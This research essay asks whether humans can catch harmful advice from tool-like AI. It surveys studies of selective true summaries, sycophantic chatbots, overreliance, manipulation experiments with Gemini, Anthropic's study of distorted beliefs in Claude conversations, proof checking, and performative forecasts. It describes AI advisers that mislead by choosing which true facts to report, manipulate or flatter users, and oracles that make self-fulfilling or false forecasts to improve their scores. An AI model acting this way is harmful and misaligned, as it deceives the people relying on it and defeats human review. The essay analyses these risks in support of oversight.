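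People can't easily fix this by comparing several summaries and choosing the best, because they don't know the full plan being summarized. Armstrong suggested training the system on toy problems where people know the whole plan, but he doubted that its accuracy on those problems would carry over to plans that affect the whole future. He thought spot checks were worth having but offered little security.

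A commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed a machine whose workings nobody could see. Karnofsky had written that a tool would give people transparent views of its reasoning, and that they would have no reason to fear it was deliberately misleading them. The commenter gave the example of a spam filter, whose method anyone can understand even though nobody reads the weight it gives to each word. Someone else replied that nearly everything else in use was more opaque than that filter. Understanding the method is also not enough for Armstrong's reader, who needs to know why the system gave a particular answer. Someone may fully understand how a chess program searches without knowing why it chose a particular move.

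### True statements that mislead

A summary can mislead a careful reader without containing a single false statement. Suppose a reader thinks a plan is as likely to be sound as unsound, and ten independent facts bear on the question. Each fact in the plan's favour has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that it is twice as likely to turn up if the plan is sound. Each fact against is twice as likely to turn up if the plan is unsound. If there are five of each, the odds that the plan is sound are

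$$1 \times 2^5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 1,$$

so the reader should remain undecided. If the summary contains only the five favourable facts, the reader who takes them at face value gets $2^5 = 32$, or odds of 32 to 1. That is a 97% probability that the plan is sound.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a formal model in which a speaker can state or omit each feature of a situation. The listener assumes that each stated feature is very probably true, but does not ask why the speaker left out the rest.

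Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, argued that a listener has to update on the fact that the speaker, following some rule, chose to report these facts, and not just on the facts themselves. In his example, someone has a coin that might favour heads or tails, flips it ten times, and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided which flips to report.

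The same applies to the five favourable facts. Assume that each of the ten facts had a two-in-three chance of being favourable if the plan is sound and a one-in-three chance if it is not. A reader who knows that there are ten facts should conclude the following:

| How the adviser selects facts | Odds that the plan is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shows five at random | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Shows five favourable facts if there are at least five | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
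| Shows every favourable fact | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A reader who knows that the adviser shows every favourable fact can work out that the missing five are unfavourable, and so loses nothing. In the middle row, the reader correctly allows for the selection but is still too confident about this plan, because a plan with nine favourable facts would have produced the same summary.

Yudkowsky also warned against dismissing an argument just because someone selected it. If the adviser in the bottom row had shown eight favourable facts, the odds would be 64 to 1. In the comments, he said that a listener's belief should rise with each good point a one-sided speaker makes and drop sharply when the speaker stops, since the listener then knows no more are coming.

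### Flattering advisers and rational readers

*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) models how listeners learn from speakers who may want to persuade rather than inform. Its example is a drug-company researcher who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. In the model, credulous listeners learn quickly from helpful speakers but are easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners consider what else the speaker could have said. They take longer to reach the truth but recover it more accurately, even from a speaker who cares only about persuasion.

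Flattery makes the problem harder because the selection changes with the reader's opinion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a user who states a guess and receives new examples that the adviser has drawn as though the guess were true. The user believes that the examples come from the real world and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If $d_0$ is what the user knew at the start, $d_1$ is the new example and $h$ is any hypothesis, they proved that

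$$E[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

In the model, the user picks each guess with a probability equal to their belief in it, so the examples appear as often as the user already expected. The examples therefore don't change users' beliefs on average, but individual users still grow more confident. If a thousand users began undecided between two theories, after a long conversation about half would be nearly certain of one theory and about half would be nearly certain of the other.

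In a test of this, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In one group, a chatbot chose sequences that fitted each person's guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2". These sequences also obeyed the real rule, so they were true examples, but only 8.4% of the group discovered it. In a group that saw random even numbers, 29.5% did. Among people who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot with no instructions about which sequences to choose, 5.9% discovered the rule.

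Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a warning would help. In their simulation, a user repeatedly voices an opinion on a yes-or-no question. Each time, the chatbot draws two relevant facts and mentions one. In an impartial reply, the fact is chosen at random, while in a flattering reply, it is the one that most supports the opinion the user just voiced. The chatbot does not choose facts to produce any particular final belief. At each level of flattery, the researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the wrong answer.

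Users who assumed that the chatbot was impartial reached false certainty significantly more often even when only a tenth of its replies were flattering and all of them were true. The researchers then simulated users who knew exactly how the flattery worked and estimated how often it occurred as they went along. These users reached false certainty much less often at every level of flattery, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when at least a fifth of the replies were flattering. A flattering chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous to them than one that could invent facts. The researchers suggest that choosing among true facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them.

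This is compatible with the more hopeful result from Fang and colleagues, because vigilance can bring most readers closer to the truth while a minority still see a series of facts that misleads them. Chandra and colleagues also compare their finding with Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor raises the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

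The same thing can happen with plans. Suppose that 30 of every 100 plans are sound, and a reader approves any plan with at least a 50% chance of being sound. An adviser writes favourable summaries for all 30 sound plans and for 30 of the 70 unsound ones. The reader knows this, correctly calculates that a plan with a favourable summary has a 50% chance of being sound, and approves all 60. The reader has made no error, but half of the approved plans are unsound. With honest summaries, the reader would have approved only the 30 sound plans.

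Readers can do better by consulting more than one source. Courts do this by hearing two opposed sides, each with a motive to bring out what the other omits. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* argues that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but much less reliable when it has many. Readers can also choose their questions. In *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026), speakers lie whenever the truth does not favour them, but in certain cases a listener can still design questions that approximate the truth. Strategic speakers can undermine this method by misleading the listener about how their statements relate to the facts.

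### When a fixed display is enough

All the advisers above choose between messages by some standard. Karnofsky's fixed printing routine doesn't, so it can't pick the more persuasive of two displays. It would print the treatment plan it had found for Viliam_Bur's patient, however bad, and couldn't produce the false prognosis.

A fixed display can still leave things out, but readers can learn what it omits. If a map never shows tolls, drivers find out and check for them elsewhere, like the reader in the table who knows the adviser's rule. An explanation tailored to each reader has no such stable pattern to learn. This argument is strong and applies to a lot of useful software.

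Using a fixed routine to explain a plan requires a result that the routine can present at readable length. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might build a superhuman planner whose thoughts could be translated without any reasoning about what people understand, but he thought it would "at the least be hard". He suspected that human speech depends on reasoning about consequences, even though talking doesn't feel that way. If so, a routine that could explain any plan in plain words might need to predict how readers will respond to its explanations.

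The display must also show more than the quantities the program has optimised. For example, the earlier plan moved both ambulances into town and left a remote valley waiting 40 minutes. A display of the average response time would make that plan look like an improvement, while a map of the two ambulance stations would make the problem obvious, even though neither display is designed to deceive.

A fixed display offers less protection if the search behind it takes the reader into account. Armstrong imagined a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would stop after the first few deaths, so a search that ranks plans by what would happen once people had read them would give this one a low score. But the same search would favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* noted that considering what people will accept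 might produce either seductive plans or more reasonable ones. The search therefore has to ignore readers' reactions too, as it does in Katja Grace's search over plans.

People can reintroduce the selection if they follow Karnofsky's advice to keep adjusting the program until its plans look safe. If a reviewer catches 99 of every 100 unsafe plans, and every adjustment so far has produced another unsafe plan, the chance that at least one has passed after 70 independent attempts is about 50%. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever display wins the most approval is doing the same thing as the booking site with its two hundred wordings, even if each display is a fixed routine. A few adjustments are a very weak search, but the danger grows with the number of attempts.

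Sometimes people do not need the explanation. A laboratory can make the protein from Yudkowsky's DNA example and test whether it folds and kills cancer cells, and the result does not depend on how persuasive the system's explanation was. One commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed a machine that receives only a set of axioms and a statement to prove or disprove. A separate program could check its proofs line by line. But a plan that a country can try only once cannot be tested this way, so whoever approves it has to rely much more on the summary.

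## Whether the person who receives the advice can catch bad answers

Holden Karnofsky's tool leaves every decision to a person, so its safety depends partly on how often that person rejects bad answers. The person will reject a bad answer only if the display contains some sign of the fault and they look at it and know enough to recognise the sign. A patient who reads the name of an unfamiliar drug, for example, may have no way to judge it.

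Researchers usually test whether people catch bad advice by planting wrong answers in what an assistant tells them. One common measure, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction, is how often people switch from their first answer to the adviser's. Counting agreement alone would overstate reliance, because some people would have given the same answer anyway.

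### How often people accept wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), 1,372 people took part in Shaw and Nave's three experiments. They worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is usually wrong. They could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether it was right.

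In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the assistant followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. The second figure probably overstates how easily the assistant could mislead people in general, because those who already felt sure of an answer had less reason to consult it. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* reports that people accepted wrong answers 73.2% of the time across all three experiments.

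PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people solved about 46% of the puzzles without help, 71% when the assistant was right and 31% when it was wrong. If people treated every assistant the same way, their accuracy with one that was right a fraction $p$ of the time would be $71p + 31(1-p)$ per cent. That exceeds 46% once $p$ passes 37.5%, so even a fairly poor assistant would help on average. Trust is therefore a sensible policy for puzzles, where every mistake is equally serious, but a bad one where a single mistake can outweigh thousands of good answers.

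Consulting the assistant also raised people's confidence, even when it led them to the wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice become less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice is wrong and the researchers pay for accuracy. A reviewer may therefore approve a hard case that they would otherwise have passed to someone else.

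### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. In the experiment most relevant to catching errors, the model was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt about 95% sure of. Other students saw only a one-line message naming the supposed answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

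| Adviser and its record | Students told the right answer each time | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| One-line message, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| One-line message, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

Students who learned the right answers came to distrust the bad adviser. Those who didn't learn the answers followed the bad adviser about as often as the good one (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). People often ask for advice because they don't know the answer, and many never find out whether the advice was right.

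The top left figure is the worrying one for a tool that works well. Two-thirds of the students gave up a correct answer they were nearly certain of because an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. In an earlier experiment, which used questions students were unsure about, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded them of a false answer in 96% of cases, though there were only 24 cases. Across all the final conversations in that experiment, students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

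Short messages did much less damage than conversations, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's plain display. But the final answer was always wrong, so a student who ignored every message would have done perfectly. We therefore can't tell from this result whether students read the messages carefully or ignored them.

The students had some ability to tell true answers from false ones. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, those who disagreed with it accepted 84% of its true answers and 57% of its false ones. The researchers had chosen questions on which the students felt confident, so the students' prior knowledge may have helped them. In another experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%.

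Explanations help people catch bad answers less than one might expect. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Giving sources helped people reject wrong answers, and people relied less on bad advice when checking was more worthwhile. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that some users make the opposite mistake and hesitate to accept predictions far more accurate than a human's, so a reviewer who rejects everything suspicious will reject good advice too.

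### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Many decisions, unlike quiz questions, have no right answer. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions for Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. The 10,101 participants included 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

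Each person gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy, how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third of them, the control group, then turned over information cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In one chat group they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts, and in the other they told it to use manipulative tactics. Everyone then gave their view again. Because the cards were one-sided, the experiments compare the chats with slanted reading, not neutral information.

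Afterwards, people could act on their view by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus, investing a bonus in their chosen funds, or giving up some of it for a trial of the supplement. They could also ask to consult a financial or health adviser. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but people believed their money was at stake.

The researchers counted people as having switched if they began on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. They counted people who began neutral or in agreement as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

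| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for a consultation | 17% | 19% | 20% |
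| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for a consultation | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effect in finance, where it changed both beliefs and investments. Some of that change could be ordinary learning, since a conversation may have helped people understand the funds. In policy, both versions of the model had more effect than the cards on beliefs and petitions, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, the model told to manipulate persuaded more people to switch than the cards did, while the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users. These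 results don't measure how often people were harmed, because neither option in each choice was wrong.

Responses also differed by country. People in India differed significantly from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while people in the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign, donate, pay or ask for a consultation, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to donate and to strengthen their views on policy. These comparisons pool the cards with the conversations, so they show how readily people in each country were influenced but don't isolate the model's added effect.

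To measure the model's behaviour separately from its effect, the researchers used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model with only a hidden goal. But people switched sides on policy at similar rates with the two models, 49% and 46% respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant.

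People changed their beliefs less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, and the model may have produced more appeals to fear when people were already resisting. The counts are also rough, because the labels from the language model that flagged these cues matched experts' labels on 95% of clear examples but human raters' labels on only 57% of a set rich in borderline cases. A company that screens an adviser for such cues would therefore miss much of the risk, particularly from an adviser that misleads by selecting true facts.

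People often failed to notice the slant. On a five-point scale for how balanced and objective the model was, people who talked to the version with a hidden goal rated it 3.7 on average in policy, 3.6 in finance and 2.5 in health. It also persuaded people least in health.

Both versions of the model argued for a side, which Karnofsky's tool would not do. The closest condition to such a tool was in a test with simulated users, where the researchers told the model only to help the user decide. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies in that condition, compared with 22.3% when it had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate.

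### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Experiments show what people accept when researchers deliberately give them bad advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for bad advice in ordinary use. The team, which included researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values.

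About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. The researchers calculated that a rate of 0.076% would still mean 76,000 severe cases in a hundred million conversations a day.

They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 doesn't show how often users fail to catch a severe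 distortion, because the first figure also includes harm from moderate cases.

The classifications are also somewhat imprecise. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a case the human rated "moderate" could be classified as "severe" and still count toward that 95%.

Flattery was the most common cause of distorted beliefs, followed by false precision about things nobody can know. Most often, users sought out the distortion and built on it. For example, someone who believed that a neighbour was spying on them would ask for confirmation, receive it, and return with a larger theory. Such a person is not checking the answer, because it is the one they hoped for. Users also rated the flagged conversations more favourably than average, which matters if developers train on ratings.

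Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software. Part of the difference must come from how personal the first two subjects are. But a programmer can also run the code to see whether it works, and someone told that their partner is a narcissist has no comparable test.

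### Answers that a machine can check

Mathematics offers the best protection. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page paper, written by an AI system, that proves the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two very large $n \times n$ grids of numbers therefore takes about $n^{2.25}$ arithmetic operations, and no method can have a lower rate of growth.

Hardly anyone could judge such a paper by reading it. But OpenAI also supplied a proof of the central statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). The statement fits in a short, readable file. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from its 257,771 lines of code and ran it through two separate checkers (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). Both accepted it and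 found no hidden assumptions.

Persuasive writing does not help a false proof pass the checker, because the checker follows fixed rules. A reader who trusts the checker can ignore who wrote the proof and how it was found, and only has to read one file instead of judging 111 pages.

Someone still has to compare that file carefully with the paper, because the checker only verifies that the proof establishes the statement in the file. The file counts additions, subtractions and multiplications, while the paper's theorem also allows division. This difference is small, since the mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. The Lean proof also leaves out the paper's lower limit on the number of multiplications and divisions needed for each size of matrix.

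Who writes the theorem statement therefore matters. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean. This is safe for the steps of a proof, because Lean's checker would reject a bad step no matter who wrote it. But the checker doesn't test whether the statement was translated correctly, so it would accept a proof of an easier theorem than the one people wanted.

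Even a faithful statement may address the wrong question. The 9/4 theorem would not help an engineer who wants a weather simulation to run faster, because it concerns how the number of operations grows, and Maier notes that it would not change practical computing. Likewise, a checker could correctly certify that the earlier plan, with both ambulances in town, gives the shortest average response time, even though callers in the remote valley would wait 40 minutes.

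People may also not understand a proof that has been checked. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the 9/4 paper also contained a major result about detecting repeated items in a list, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. Understanding came more slowly, through work such as Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), which explained the faster method OpenAI had published in October.

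Some practical advice can have the same protection. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests proving that a smart contract (an agreement that runs as software) limits its owner's liability, or that a set of security policies achieves its purpose "given certain assumptions". A proof can't show whether those assumptions hold in the real world. In a plan to reform a pension system, nearly all of the difficulty lies in such assumptions.

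### How many harmful answers get through

Suppose an adviser gives $N$ answers, a fraction $b$ of them are harmful, and people catch a fraction $c$ of the harmful ones. The number that get through is

$$N \times b \times (1 - c).$$

A million conversations at the 0.076% rate for severe distortion would contain 760 harmful ones. If users caught them as often as the students in Jones's experiments rejected false answers, the results would be:

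| Reader's situation | Catch rate | Harmful answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen the adviser proved wrong four times | 79% | 160 |
| Same bad adviser, but never told it was wrong | 52% | 365 |
| Has seen the adviser proved right four times | 33% | 509 |
| Same good adviser, and unsure of the answer | 4% | 730 |

Real users differ from students answering quiz questions, and those who want a delusion confirmed may catch even fewer bad answers. The table only illustrates how much depends on the reader, since the adviser is equally harmful in every row.

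Trust in an adviser usually grows because the adviser improves. Suppose a careful check finds 90% of harmful answers, but people check fewer answers each year. The share of harmful answers they catch is then 0.9 times the share of answers they check.

| Year | Harmful answers per million | Share checked | Catch rate | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% | 81% | 190 |
| 2 | 500 | 50% | 45% | 275 |
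| 3 | 250 | 10% | 9% | 228 |

By the third year the adviser is four times safer than at the start, but more harm gets through. A catch rate of $c$ reduces harm as much as making the adviser $1/(1-c)$ times safer. In year 1 that factor is about 5.3, so people could stop checking without increasing harm only once the adviser was more than five times as safe. Reviewers also cost money, which gives organisations a reason to stop checking sooner.

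People who can check only some answers can focus on those about irreversible decisions. If one answer in twenty concerns such a decision and a check catches 90% of mistakes, then checking all of those answers takes half as much work as checking a random tenth of all answers, and it catches 90% of the irreversible mistakes instead of 9%. Telling users what the checks found should help too, because the students rejected a bad adviser much more often once they knew its record.

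The formula assumes that people catch every kind of harmful answer equally often. Suppose that 90 of 100 harmful answers are ordinary mistakes, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other ten are manipulative answers, found by searching for whatever reviewers would approve, and reviewers catch only 10% of them. Nine of each kind get through, so manipulative answers make up a tenth of the harmful answers but half of those that people act on. Someone who tested reviewers only on ordinary mistakes would expect 10 of the 100 harmful answers to get through, but 18 would.

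## Forecasts that change the events they forecast

People can test a forecast by waiting to see what happens, and persuasive wording doesn't help a wrong one pass. But some forecasts come true because people read them. Suppose an AI system that only answers questions estimates that a bank will probably face a run, and a newspaper publishes the estimate. Readers withdraw their savings, which causes the run. The forecast passes the test, although the bank might have survived if nobody had published it.

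A reaction function describes how people's response changes the odds. It gives the probability $g(p)$ that an event will happen once someone has announced that its probability is $p$. For the bank, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, used

$$g(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

If the newspaper announces a 30% chance of a run, the chance becomes about 25%. If it announces 75%, the chance becomes about 77%. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning they are still exactly right after people have read them and reacted. Mathematicians call them fixed points, because $g(p) = p$.

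### Whether a public forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts his argument. A traffic forecast can also invalidate itself if it predicts an empty road and drivers switch to that road and fill it.

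Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon in separate work. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, a continuous reaction function is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It must therefore touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result.

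The argument fails if the line has a break. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified Covid-19 example. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast above 50% makes the chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100%, so no forecast is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another difficulty. Even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

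Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues brought the problem into machine learning with an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction* (2020). They called a model stable if its use produces data on which no other model would do better. A model is optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce error in this setting, learning and steering. For example, a video site can learn what its visitors like, or it can steer them towards tastes that are easier to predict.

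Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can cope even with breaks if they can randomise. In the Covid example, a forecaster could announce 50% half the time and 51% the other half. An outbreak follows every announcement of 50% and none of 51%, so outbreaks happen about as often as forecast. But these forecasts are useless to anyone who wants to know whether an outbreak is coming. Perdomo also showed that a forecast can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, even where a different forecast would make them much easier to predict.

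### How scoring for accuracy rewards influence

Forecasters often work under a proper scoring rule, a way of grading forecasts under which stating one's true expectation earns the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Squared error is an example. The event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster loses the square of the difference between that number and the forecast. The expected loss splits into two parts:

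$$\text{expected loss} = \big(g(p) - p\big)^2 + g(p)\big(1 - g(p)\big).$$

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest for a coin toss. If nobody reacts to the forecast, $g(p)$ is a constant, so the forecaster can't change the second part and does best by reporting the true probability. If people react, the forecaster can also reduce the loss by making the event more predictable.

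An example from Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, shows what this can do. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes that number come true. Heitzig's reaction function gives the following results:

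| Announced chance of success | Resulting chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

For a self-consistent forecast, the first part of the loss is zero, which leaves $p(1-p)$. An oracle that had to be self-consistent would therefore avoid 0.8 only because the result would be harder to predict. The loss is the same for 0.9 and 0.1, although 0.9 means a thriving company and 0.1 a probable failure. The founder's future would therefore depend on something other than accuracy, such as the order in which a program tries the numbers.

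An oracle that only had to minimise its loss would falsely announce that success was impossible or certain. Even a small lie lowers its total loss. If the oracle announces 0.09 instead of 0.1, the first part of its loss rises by about 0.00003, but the second part falls by about 0.004 because the startup becomes more likely to fail.

In the bank example, the system gets its lowest expected loss, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of a run to about 95%. The best reassuring forecast, about 3%, has an expected loss of 0.078. Scoring the system for accuracy therefore rewards it for causing a run.

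Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this problem can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the truth earns the best score). For each rule, they found a reaction function whose only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild smoothness conditions, a reaction function drawn at random almost never has a best-scoring forecast that is self-consistent, except possibly where some outcome has probability zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The simulations used simple linear reaction functions, so this figure is not an estimate of how far a real forecaster would stray.

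A better scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers designed rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes. But the stakes must vary enormously, perhaps from a few cents for accuracy near one-half to millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds. These rules also reward the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast over the others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error for every reaction function of a given strength.

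### Whether a real predictor would do this

All of these results assume a forecaster that compares possible forecasts by the score each would earn after people react to it. A system trained only to predict old data could not have made this comparison during training, because its forecasts could not change events that were already over.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how to use language models safely as predictors, argues that training a model on old data may not stop it from considering its own influence. Such data teaches the model neither to consider that influence nor to ignore it. The data also contains many examples of people reasoning about how forecasts will affect events, so a model asked about next year might reason the same way and look for a forecast that would come true because it was made.

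Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a model that predicts share prices. It forecasts a fall, its users sell, and the price falls. The users would all prefer the price to rise, but each of them is better off selling if the others are going to sell. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about models that push the world towards predictability in general. Such models could favour outcomes in which people die, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They raised this as a possibility and had not observed it in a language model.

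Their remedies included asking only about the past, which a forecast can't change. That rules out most questions people want forecasts for, and a model might still reason about other predictors similar to itself. They thought a model that never considers the effects of its own predictions would be better, but did not know how to ensure they got one.

Some kinds of training avoid rewarding influence. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a procedure that records what happened after the last forecast, treats that result as fixed, and moves the next forecast towards it. If the founder's oracle starts at 0.40 and always announces the last result, its forecasts go 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, and settle at 0.1. If it starts at 0.85, they climb to 0.9. The final forecast is honest, and the procedure did not select it for being predictable. But the starting number still determines whether the startup is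 likely to succeed. The procedure also assumes that the same situation comes up many times, which is rarely true of a startup.

### Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

Another approach is to forecast what would follow from each possible response. In the Covid example, the forecaster can predict a large outbreak without distancing and none with it. Both predictions stay true whatever the policymakers decide, because the forecast affects outbreaks only through their decision.

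This works only if the list of responses is detailed enough. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what he would order, so the forecast could still influence his choice of meal. The founder would have the same problem, since she would have to list how much each investor might provide and how discouraged her staff might become.

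Conditional forecasts also create a new opportunity to manipulate. Suppose a doctor will choose whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor picks the better treatment, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25 because the treatment is equally likely to succeed or fail. If the forecaster instead claims that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, and correctly forecasts 25% for the other, the doctor picks the worse one. The expected loss falls to 0.19, and the false claim is never tested because the doctor doesn't give the better treatment.

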